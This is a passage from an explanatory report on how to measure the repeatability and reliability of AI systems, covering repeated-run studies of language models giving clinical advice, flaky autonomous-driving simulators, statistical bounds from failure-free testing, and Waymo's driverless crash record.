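Dₒ is the disagreement between runs on the same case, and Dₑ is the disagreement between answers paired without regard to case. Both kappa and alpha equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

In the table, a quarter of the pairs disagree, so Dₒ is 0.25. But 17 of the 20 answers are "restart", so even answers from different patients usually match, and Dₑ is only 0.27. Alpha comes to 0.07, which is very low given that 75% of the pairs agree. If the model had answered "wait" all five times for patient B, it would have been just as repeatable on every patient, but alpha would have been 0.51 because the answers would have differed more between patients. A low alpha can therefore mean either that the runs are noisy or that most of the patients needed the same answer.

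Free text needs a different measure because two runs seldom use the same words. Researchers often convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. Harmless rewording has little effect on this score, but a change that matters can also have little effect. "Restart apixaban before discharge" and "Do not restart apixaban before discharge" are opposite instructions, but they share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may well be similar.

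### How often clinical recommendations change

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four short hospital cases to each of six models five times. Every case called for a yes-or-no decision on which doctors also differ. In one, a man with heart failure had a haemoglobin level of 6.9 g/dL, just under a common transfusion threshold of 7 g/dL. In another, a woman at risk of stroke had just been treated for a bleeding ulcer, and the models had to decide whether to restart her blood thinner before she went home.

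Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 produced the same recommendation every time, six had one run that differed from the rest, and six had two. (The invented table above has the same proportions.) The recommendations also varied between models. Based on each model's most common answer, four models recommended transfusing the man and two did not, and the models split three to three on the blood thinner.

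Landon and colleagues report that individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. This is a three-to-two split, the largest disagreement possible when a yes-or-no question is asked five times. The lowest consistency score in the study, 0.60, is therefore the lowest possible. A model that answered by coin toss would give its most common answer in 69% of runs on average, so it would be a mistake to read 0.60 as "60% reliable".

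Landon and colleagues counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so they recorded a change only when the recommended action was reversed. In the ulcer case, restarting the drug risks another bleed and withholding it risks a stroke. GPT-o1 and Grok 3 each reversed their recommendation in two of five runs, but a clinician who asked once would have seen only one recommendation. No model's output indicated that the case was a close call.

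OpenEvidence, a model trained on biomedical literature, was the only one to give the same answer in all five runs on each of the four cases. Five runs are weak evidence of repeatability, however, because a model that gives a different answer on one run in ten will still produce five matching answers 59% of the time.

The study probably overstates how often models change their advice on routine matters, because Landon and colleagues chose decisions on which guidelines give little direction. The cases were also only a few lines long, and the models could not ask for more information. All six models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

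Outputs still varied when a newer model had better information. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Thinking what treatment 30 real patients should have after cancer surgery. They gave it a structured summary of each patient and the relevant German, European and American guidelines, then ran every summary three times on different days. All three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline (68%).

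This figure is not directly comparable with the 12 out of 24 in the earlier study, because each extra run makes it less likely that all the runs will agree. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree in 73% of trials, five runs in 59% and ten runs in 35%.

Krollmann and colleagues also graded how serious the errors were. A major deviation from the guideline changes the main strategy, for example by leaving out drug treatment, and a minor one changes a detail, such as the length of treatment. Of 90 individual outputs judged against the German guidelines, 14 had a major deviation and nine a minor one. Six of the 14 recommended too much treatment, six too little, and two gave no definite recommendation. These grades apply to single outputs, whereas the 68% measures agreement between runs, so the 29 combinations in which runs differed may include differences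 of detail as well as changes of strategy.

Agreement was lower for bowel cancer than for pancreatic cancer, which Krollmann and colleagues attribute to the guidelines. After pancreatic surgery, drug treatment is indicated for most patients whose cancer has not spread. For bowel cancer, the guidelines often allow either chemotherapy or surveillance, so two runs can differ and both be acceptable. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the study had only ten patients per cancer, all from one hospital.

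Outputs can also vary in what they omit. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5.5 read the records of patients awaiting knee replacement and drafted a checklist of cost-related matters for the clinician to raise. Experts had already decided which items each patient's checklist needed. In 24 cases run three times each, 126 of the 180 necessary items (70%) appeared in all three checklists. Between any two runs, the verdict on whether the checklist was safe changed in one to three of the 24 cases.

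A missing item is easy to overlook because a checklist doesn't show what another run would have added. Ma and colleagues used full medical records, which are closer to practice than vignettes. However, they chose the 24 cases by number of necessary items rather than at random, and no clinician used the checklists with a patient.

### Steady averages can hide changing answers

A system's overall score can stay almost constant while its answers to individual questions change. In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that receives a patient's identifier and a cut-off time, then decides which records and images to look up. They ran it five times with GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,800 questions about hospital records and 989 questions that also involved chest X-rays. Typical tasks were to predict a patient's next prescriptions or list the findings on an X-ray. They scored each answer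 by F1, which falls when an answer omits correct items or includes wrong ones.

On the records-only questions, the overall score stayed between 59.3 and 59.6 in all five runs. But on 19% of those questions at least one run scored differently from the others, and on 29% at least one run gave a different set of answers. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average, but a clinician who sees only one run may get one that omits the patient's diagnosis.

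The X-ray questions show how far apart the measures can lie on real data:

| Agreement over five runs, questions with X-rays | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical set of answers in all five runs | 29.7% |
| Identical F1 score in all five runs | 70.5% |
| Pairs of runs with identical F1 score | 79.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha of the F1 scores | 0.882 |

The first figure makes clinical agreement look lower than it is. Wu and colleagues explain that many of the answers were free text, so two runs could name the same finding in different words and be counted as different. The alpha probably overstates agreement. It compares scores instead of answers, so two runs that name different wrong diagnoses both score zero and count as agreeing perfectly. It also treats a small difference in score as a small disagreement, even if the difference comes from one important drug.

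Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise with evidence selected in advance, so the model no longer had to search. Its answers became more repeatable, with identical sets in all five runs on 41.6% of the X-ray questions, up from 29.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average. Searching had given the agent more ways to diverge, but it had also found useful evidence that the fixed selection missed.

The test covers thousands of questions and uses a model from 2026. But Wu and colleagues repeated the runs for only one model, because of the cost. They also marked the answers against past records, and an answer that differs from the record may still be medically sound.

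### Changes of wording and changes of content

Much of the variation in free text is only rewording. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a low temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 76% to 99% of the outputs were unique. But the average similarity of meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97, and Buskila concludes that the outputs differed overwhelmingly in wording rather than meaning.

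For many questions, the answers almost certainly differ only in wording. Ten definitions of afibrinogenaemia, a rare bleeding disorder, were all worded differently but had the same content. The similarity scores are weaker evidence of this than they look, though. When Buskila used the same type of score to compare the models' answers with the reference answers, every model averaged about 0.85, although another model that marked the answers for correctness rated them very differently. One model attributed an inherited bone disease to the wrong gene, a one-word error that barely affects a similarity score but makes the answer useless. Buskila also cautions that such scores have a high floor, so a similarity of 0.95 should be compared with something like 0.85 rather than zero.

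Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran far more repetitions. They gave three models 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases of rare disease, with five prompts that each asked for a different style of reasoning. They ran every combination 100 times, which produced 912,000 answers. Their score for repeatability of meaning is the average cosine between pairs of answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

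S = (average cosine + 1) ÷ 2

The rescaling makes the numbers look better. Two texts score 0.5 even when their embeddings have a cosine of 0, which indicates no similarity.

They also looked inside the models. At each step in the text, they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities over its 30 likeliest next tokens. They averaged this over the whole text and all the runs to get H̄, then turned it into a score:

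R = 1 − H̄ ÷ log₂ 30

A high score means that the model usually gave one next token a high probability, but its advice can still differ between runs. For the borderline emergency patient, "admit" and "discharge" are almost equally likely. If the model gives each word a probability of one half (1 bit of entropy) and the next 200 tokens are practically certain, the average entropy is 1/201 of a bit and R is 0.999. About half of the runs would still advise admission and the other half discharge.

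Their internal score for reproducibility has a similar gap, because it compares the average entropy under different prompts. If the model diagnosed meningitis under one prompt and migraine under another, with equal certainty, the score would be perfect.

The prompt did affect repeatability. Asking GPT-4 to reason in a Bayesian way (starting from a prior probability and updating it) made the meaning of its answers more repeatable than the other prompts did. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model known to be in the test, gave the answers whose meaning changed least between prompts. This consistency is hard to read as a sign of clinical quality, and Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model may have less capacity to adapt to the prompt.

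A more direct approach is to extract the clinical content and compare it. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenges of Auditing* for 50 questions patients had posted online. They asked GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each question three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the API, the interface that programmers and most researchers use. They also tested ChatGPT Health, a version of the service for health questions, with GPT-5.3. They listed the clinical concepts each answer added, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals, and measured the overlap between two answers as the number of concepts in both divided by the number in either.

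| Average overlap between two answers to the same question | Same access route | Website against API |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | 65% | 62% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Web pages cited, GPT-5.4 | 17–18% | 11% |
| Web domains cited, GPT-5.4 | 39% | 30% |

The first column measures repeatability and the second measures reproducibility. Most of the variation in clinical concepts occurred even when nothing was changed, and switching between website and API added only about three percentage points. Two answers that each named six concepts and shared four or five would have an overlap of roughly 65%. A concept can be minor, so this doesn't mean that a third of the advice changed. The levels of care named in the answers, such as self-care or an emergency visit, followed the same pattern.

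The cited sources varied much more. Two answers to the same question, obtained in the same way, shared fewer than one in five of their cited web pages. A clinician who checks the references for one answer has therefore checked few of those that another patient asking the same question will see.

The clearest differences between the website and the API were in style. GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue the conversation in 98% of answers on the website but in only 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 67% on the website and 99% through the API. Such invitations matter medically if they lead patients to mention a symptom they had forgotten. Pu and colleagues conclude that results from API tests may not apply to the product that patients use. They ran their tests with memory, personal settings and connected medical records switched off, and any of these could widen the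 gap.

### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Several of these researchers report that consistency and accuracy are independent. The plainest evidence comes from *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026), which tested five small models at temperature zero on 600 medical questions, each phrased in five ways. The test measures stability under rewording, since no prompt was repeated exactly. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but had the lowest accuracy, between 33% and 43.5% depending on the set of questions. On 77 of 200 licensing-exam questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five phrasings. Llama 3.2 changed its answers more often but was more accurate, answering 49% to 65% of questions correctly.

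In one of the hospital cases, a man's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had risen slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging him all five times it was asked. Landon and colleagues note that it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Anyone who checked the advice by repeating the question would have been reassured by the consistent answers.

Shyr and colleagues tested whether the repeatability of GPT-4's answers to the exam questions was linked to correct diagnosis. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between the cases GPT-4 got right and those it got wrong. With the fifth, higher internal repeatability went with correct diagnoses. These results do not prove that repeatability and correctness are independent. The study classified cases as right or wrong using physicians' reviews of GPT-4's answers from an earlier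 study, not reviews of the 100 new runs. If GPT-4 gives different answers to a question, a review of one answer is weak evidence of whether the others are correct.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, scored consistency and correctness on the same runs. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if it came up at least nine times. When no answer came up that often, they counted the model as right if the correct option was its most common answer or tied for most common. The table gives results for three small models on medical exam questions at a temperature of 0.7.

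| Model | Questions answered consistently | Right when consistent | Right when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 60% | 79% | about 63% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 70% | 58% | about 50% |
| BioMistral-7B | 34% | 20% | about 39% |

Consistent answers were more likely to be right than inconsistent ones for the two better models, but less likely for BioMistral. It is therefore too strong to call consistency and correctness "independent". Consistency can help predict correctness, but the strength and direction of the relationship depend on the model. A hospital would have to measure the relationship on its own cases before relying on it.

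Pinhanez and colleagues also found that models with lower overall accuracy tend to be less accurate even when their answers are consistent. Across models on the medical questions at a temperature of 0.3, the correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy among consistent answers was 0.91.

Errors in larger models are harder to detect by repeating questions. At the same temperature, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of general-knowledge questions consistently, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. Repeating the questions would have exposed almost none of its errors. However, these were multiple-choice questions with four options, and the recent models in the cancer and records studies still varied when they had to write their own answers.

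Reducing variation doesn't necessarily reduce error. Krollmann and colleagues combined the three runs for each patient into a single recommendation by majority vote. Of the combined recommendations, 70% fully matched the German guidelines, compared with 74% of the individual outputs. With 30 patients the difference means little, but there is no sign that voting helped.

### From pass or fail to a pass rate

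A simulated driving test usually ends in a pass or a fail, depending, for example, on whether the car kept at least a metre away from the pedestrian. If the car can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, the pass rate over repeated runs is more useful than a single result.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky scenarios were common in two open-source simulators and five test set-ups. They also found that flakiness can significantly affect automated searches for dangerous scenarios, which select the next scenario based on earlier results. Osikowicz and colleagues' estimate for the CARLA simulator, mentioned earlier, also suggests that flaky scenarios are common.

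To measure a pass rate, engineers fix the scenario (road, weather, starting positions, behaviour of other road users), the software version and the acceptance criterion. They then run the scenario many times, restarting the simulator each time so that nothing carries over. If the car passes 17 of 20 runs, the estimated pass rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. Twenty runs are enough to show that the result varies under the same conditions, but too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in three from one in thirty.

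Software teams often rerun a flaky test after it fails and accept a later pass. This is reasonable if the test equipment caused the failure, but dangerous if the car did. If three attempts are allowed, a car that hits the pedestrian in half of all runs will pass 87.5% of the time. Requiring a pass in every scenario also causes problems. A car with a 98% chance of passing each of 50 scenarios will pass them all only 36% of the time, so it could fail one day and pass the next without any change to the car.

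Average pass rates mislead in driving tests, as averages do in medicine, so engineers need the pass rate for each scenario. A car that passes each of 100 scenarios on 99% of runs has the same average pass rate as a car that always passes 99 of them and always fails the other. The first car fails occasionally in every scenario, while the second has a repeatable fault that engineers can replay and investigate.

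A pass rate also leaves out information about near misses. Suppose a car passes all 20 runs of two scenarios, with a gap to the pedestrian of 1.02 to 1.10 metres in the first and three to four metres in the second. Both pass rates are 100%, but the car is centimetres from failing the first scenario. Recording the smallest gap on every run shows this without any extra runs.

### Telling the simulator's variation from the vehicle's

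A flaky result may come from the simulator, the driving software or the interaction between them. Engineers can look for the source by removing one part at a time.

To test the simulator, testers replace the driving software with a fixed list of steering and braking commands, so any difference in the car's path between runs must come from the simulator or the computer running it. The 2021 study of game engines applied the same logic to CARLA, varying the configuration and the hardware load to find conditions in which repeated runs differ negligibly.

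Engineers test the driving software by replaying stored sensor data and comparing the software's commands between runs. The replay has to preserve the original timing. If it supplies each camera frame only when the software is ready, the test will miss the late and reordered messages that cause variation in a real vehicle. Stored data also doesn't change with the car's movements. If the software brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the replay still shows the camera's view from the original drive.

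Suppose a simulated car given fixed commands stops within about 2 centimetres of the same place on every run, but its stopping point varies by 30 centimetres when the driving software is in control. If the software still gives identical commands every time engineers replay the same stored sensor data, it is repeatable but unstable, because it turns tiny differences in the simulated scene into large differences in braking. Making the simulator exact would make the test results consistent, but it would also hide this instability. The car would remain just as sensitive on a real road, where the differences are much larger than 2 centimetres.

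If the car's stopping point varies by 30 centimetres even with fixed commands, the simulator is too erratic for the test, and a pass rate measured on it is weak evidence of how the car performs. If replaying stored data with the original timing produces different commands, the variation starts in the vehicle's own software or computer. Subtracting the simulator's share from the total variation works only when the two sources act independently, which they don't when the car reacts to what it sees.

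Engineers do better to use a simulator that repeats exactly and introduce variation on purpose. They might shift the pedestrian's starting point by a few centimetres or change the brightness slightly, and record the random seed for each run. The runs still yield a pass rate, but it reflects variations the engineers chose instead of the load on their computer. They can also replay any failure if the driving software repeats exactly too.

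## Showing by statistics that failures are rare enough

A car that passes all twenty runs of a simulated scenario may still fail too often on the road. When a system has passed every test, statistics can put an upper limit on its failure rate. A few hundred or a few thousand cases give a useful limit for many medical tools, but for deaths on the road and catastrophic failures in the air, a useful limit requires far more testing than a developer can normally finish before release.

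### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and a tester tries *n* cases drawn independently. The chance that the system passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the chatbot example. After *n* passes, the tester can reverse the reasoning and reject every value of *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

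(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a hospital tries a triage tool on 300 patients and sees no dangerous errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the test has not ruled out a rate just under 1%. In a department that sees 50,000 patients a year, that would mean almost 500 dangerous errors.

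A single error among the 300 patients raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need about 475 patients in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%. The bound also describes only the average patient. If 15 of the 300 were children, finding no errors among those 15 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 18% in children.

Repeated attempts weaken the result, as they do with flaky driving tests. If the manufacturer makes five attempts, each on fresh patients, and reports only a success, a tool with a true error rate of 1% has a 22% chance of getting a clean report.

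### Miles and flight hours

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 0.0000000109 per mile and 3 ÷ *p* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

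If nobody died in those 275 million miles, they would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. If people did die, but at a rate 20% below that of human drivers, the cars would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show that the difference is unlikely to be luck. Over that distance, there would be about 43 deaths, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety for deaths and injuries.

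The problem is harder in aviation, where engineers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a similar case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so if 10,000 copies ran at the same time, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

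They also examined ways round the problem, such as testing faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs in service. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time in their example falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so this method doesn't shorten its testing. The method does suit a classifier that reads stored scans, but somebody has to establish the right diagnosis for each scan, and this limits the test long before computing time does.

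Another approach is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix faults. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to these figures and calculated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

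They also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, this is about one system failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of system failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour, and testing cannot determine the actual value because joint failures are too rare to observe. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

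Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest". For example, if all failure rates seem equally likely at the start, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

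According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding integrity level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Studies of language models often report thousands of outputs that come from far fewer cases. Suppose a hospital runs a model five times on each of 200 cases and collects 1,000 outputs. If runs on the same case tend to succeed or fail together, the repeat runs add little information about the overall failure rate.

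The within-case correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if runs on the same case are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If a tool is wrong on 2% of outputs and ρ is 0.8, then after getting a case wrong once, it will get that case wrong on about 80% of further runs. Its chance of being wrong on another patient's case is still about 2%.

With *m* runs per case, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor called the design effect:

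Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

The 1,000 outputs therefore carry about as much information as 238 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 4.2). Running each case 100 times would raise the equivalent number only to 249, and no number of runs would raise it above 250.

If none of the 1,000 outputs is wrong, a tester who treats them as independent will report a bound of 0.3%. Using 238 instead of 1,000 raises the bound to 1.3%. This correction is rough because the design effect describes the precision of an average. A test with no errors also has none from which to estimate the correlation, so a cautious tester would count only the 200 cases and report 1.5%. Running 1,000 different cases once each would justify the 0.3% bound but would not measure repeatability.

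Results from different patients can be correlated too, for example because the patients share a hospital, a scanner or a clinician who writes notes in a particular way. With 30 patients from each of ten hospitals and a correlation of only 0.05 between patients at the same hospital, the design effect is 2.45. The 300 patients are then equivalent to about 122 independent patients, and the 1% bound rises to 2.5%.

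Assessors often do not know whether their tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, a growing record without failures will eventually reduce the assessor's justified confidence. This is because a very long record without failures could mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests are so closely linked that once the first passed, the others were bound to pass too. A few scattered failures can make the second explanation less plausible and allow confidence to rise again with further testing. Consecutive failures take more testing to overcome than scattered ones.

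### Cases unlike those in use, and systems that change

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Adding hard cases is good practice for finding faults, but the measured failure rate then doesn't describe ordinary use unless someone reweights the results.

The bound of 3 ÷ n is also valid only if someone notices every failure. If the doctors who review a triage tool's answers recognise only 80% of the dangerous ones, the bound rises to 3.75 ÷ n.

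The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim to be based on tests of the same version of the software. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and argue that the rest behave as before. But retraining a neural network can alter all its learned numbers, so an update meant to improve the detection of cyclists may also change how the car responds to pushchairs.

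Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and the developer then installs an update that makes the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers. The fleet still has about a 90% chance of driving its next million miles without a death. Until a death occurs, the combined record will keep improving.

Developers may reply that their systems have been improving for years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the trend in 51 months of disengagements at the robotaxi company Waymo, when a human safety driver took over from the software, to predict future disengagements. This helps with planning tests. A later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), argues against using such trends to show safety. A falling average does not mean that every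 update is an improvement, and the prediction needs to be about the latest version, which has the least data.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A nervous safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one may miss a hazard that passes without harm. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, which could itself reduce disengagements. A company that regulators or the press judge by this number has an incentive to lower it without making the car safer.

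One way to keep mileage from earlier software versions relevant is to leave a simple safety monitor unchanged while the driving software evolves. If the monitor prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues treat this as only a first approximation, because new driving software makes different mistakes, so the monitor must handle different situations.

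### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The rule of three takes no account of anything known about a car except its mileage. Its "95% confidence" describes how the test would turn out for a car whose failure rate is exactly at the bound, not a 95% probability that the tested car is safe enough.

Bayesian inference gives a probability of that kind. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But no assessor can honestly say how likely each possible rate is. When the test produces no failures, the resulting probability depends heavily on the prior, including details the assessor chose for mathematical convenience.

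Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the result under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with fatal accidents.

The assessor first chooses an engineering goal, ε, and states a probability θ that the car meets it. In the example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets it. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the death rate, because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. The assessor then states the claim to be proved, that the death rate is no higher than *p*, which here is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

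Infinitely many priors are consistent with these beliefs. Zhao and colleagues proved which one gives the lowest confidence after a clean test. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above *p*, so that the car is either 100 times better than human drivers or very slightly worse. The second possibility is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose, since a much worse car would soon have a fatal accident. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is at least

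θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor with strong prior confidence needs a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, while a sceptical one needs much more.

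The last row shows the main objection to the method, which is that the result depends mostly on the prior. An assessor who is already 95% sure of the claim needs no test driving at all. An assessor who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles without a death, but a car just worse than the human average would complete that distance without a death 47% of the time. The clean record therefore only slightly more than doubles the odds in favour of the claim, which raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

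The method can be defended on the grounds that people do have such knowledge and, to use the method, must state it where others can dispute it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the knowledge might come from verifying a simple monitor that does not use machine learning, or from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. To use that record, someone must know how many of those systems later turned out to be faulty. There is hardly any such record for a new kind of learned driving system, and a prior of 90% that it is 100 times safer than a human driver would be very hard to defend. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, in December 2025, one of the method's developers acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

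The method guarantees that there is no hidden optimism, provided that the stated beliefs are sound and the failures are independent. It never supports a claim that the car is safer than the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives. Accidents also sharply increase the mileage required. To claim a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the assessor with a 90% prior would need 79 billion miles, against about 5 billion by the classical calculation. This is because the pessimistic prior allows nothing between an excellent car and a slightly unsafe one, and 43 deaths are far too many for an excellent car unless the mileage is enormous.

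A prior is conservative only for the question the assessor asked. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected number of deaths, so using one in place of the other can produce an optimistic answer.

Zhao and colleagues extended the calculation to updates. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the claim in the 90% case, and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, all of A's miles count for B, and B needs no more driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, B must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, the requirement rises to about 170 million miles, more than A needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car is moved to a new city.

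Conservative Bayesian inference is more practical for less extreme targets. Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that a triage tool makes dangerous errors on no more than one patient in 10,000, and wants 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one in 1,000. It would need about 830 patients without a dangerous error, instead of the 2,995 that the classical calculation requires, but it would still have to justify the initial 90%.

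### What the driverless record can establish

By 2026 one company, Waymo, had driven far enough for some of these calculations to use real data. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

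| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the reductions and plots its own intervals as error bars. The counts in the table are calculated from those reductions, and the table's intervals are calculated from the counts using an exact Poisson method, which is usual for rare events. This calculation assumes that the human rate is known exactly. The assumption is reasonable with respect to chance variation, because the human figures cover billions of miles, but the intervals don't account for any error in how Waymo constructed the comparison.

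Waymo's estimate of human crashes could be wrong. It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. But for the two outcomes with many crashes, the human figure would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the reduction, and none of these problems seems nearly that large.

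The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers using older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction, with an interval of 60% to 76% by the same Poisson calculation. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

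IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others do not publish their driverless mileage. Of the crashes that a person would probably have reported, 50 involved Cruise cars and 10 involved Zoox cars, but without the mileage these counts do not show whether either company's cars are safer than human drivers.

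Waymo's data are enough to show a large reduction in injuries of any severity and in airbag deployments on the streets where it operates. They also show a large reduction in serious injuries in all the cities combined, though its size is less certain because there were only three such crashes. The data for individual cities are thinner. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. A fleet of average human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta result could easily be luck. Luck is not a plausible explanation in Los Angeles, where Waymo had no such crashes and about ten would have been expected at the human rate.

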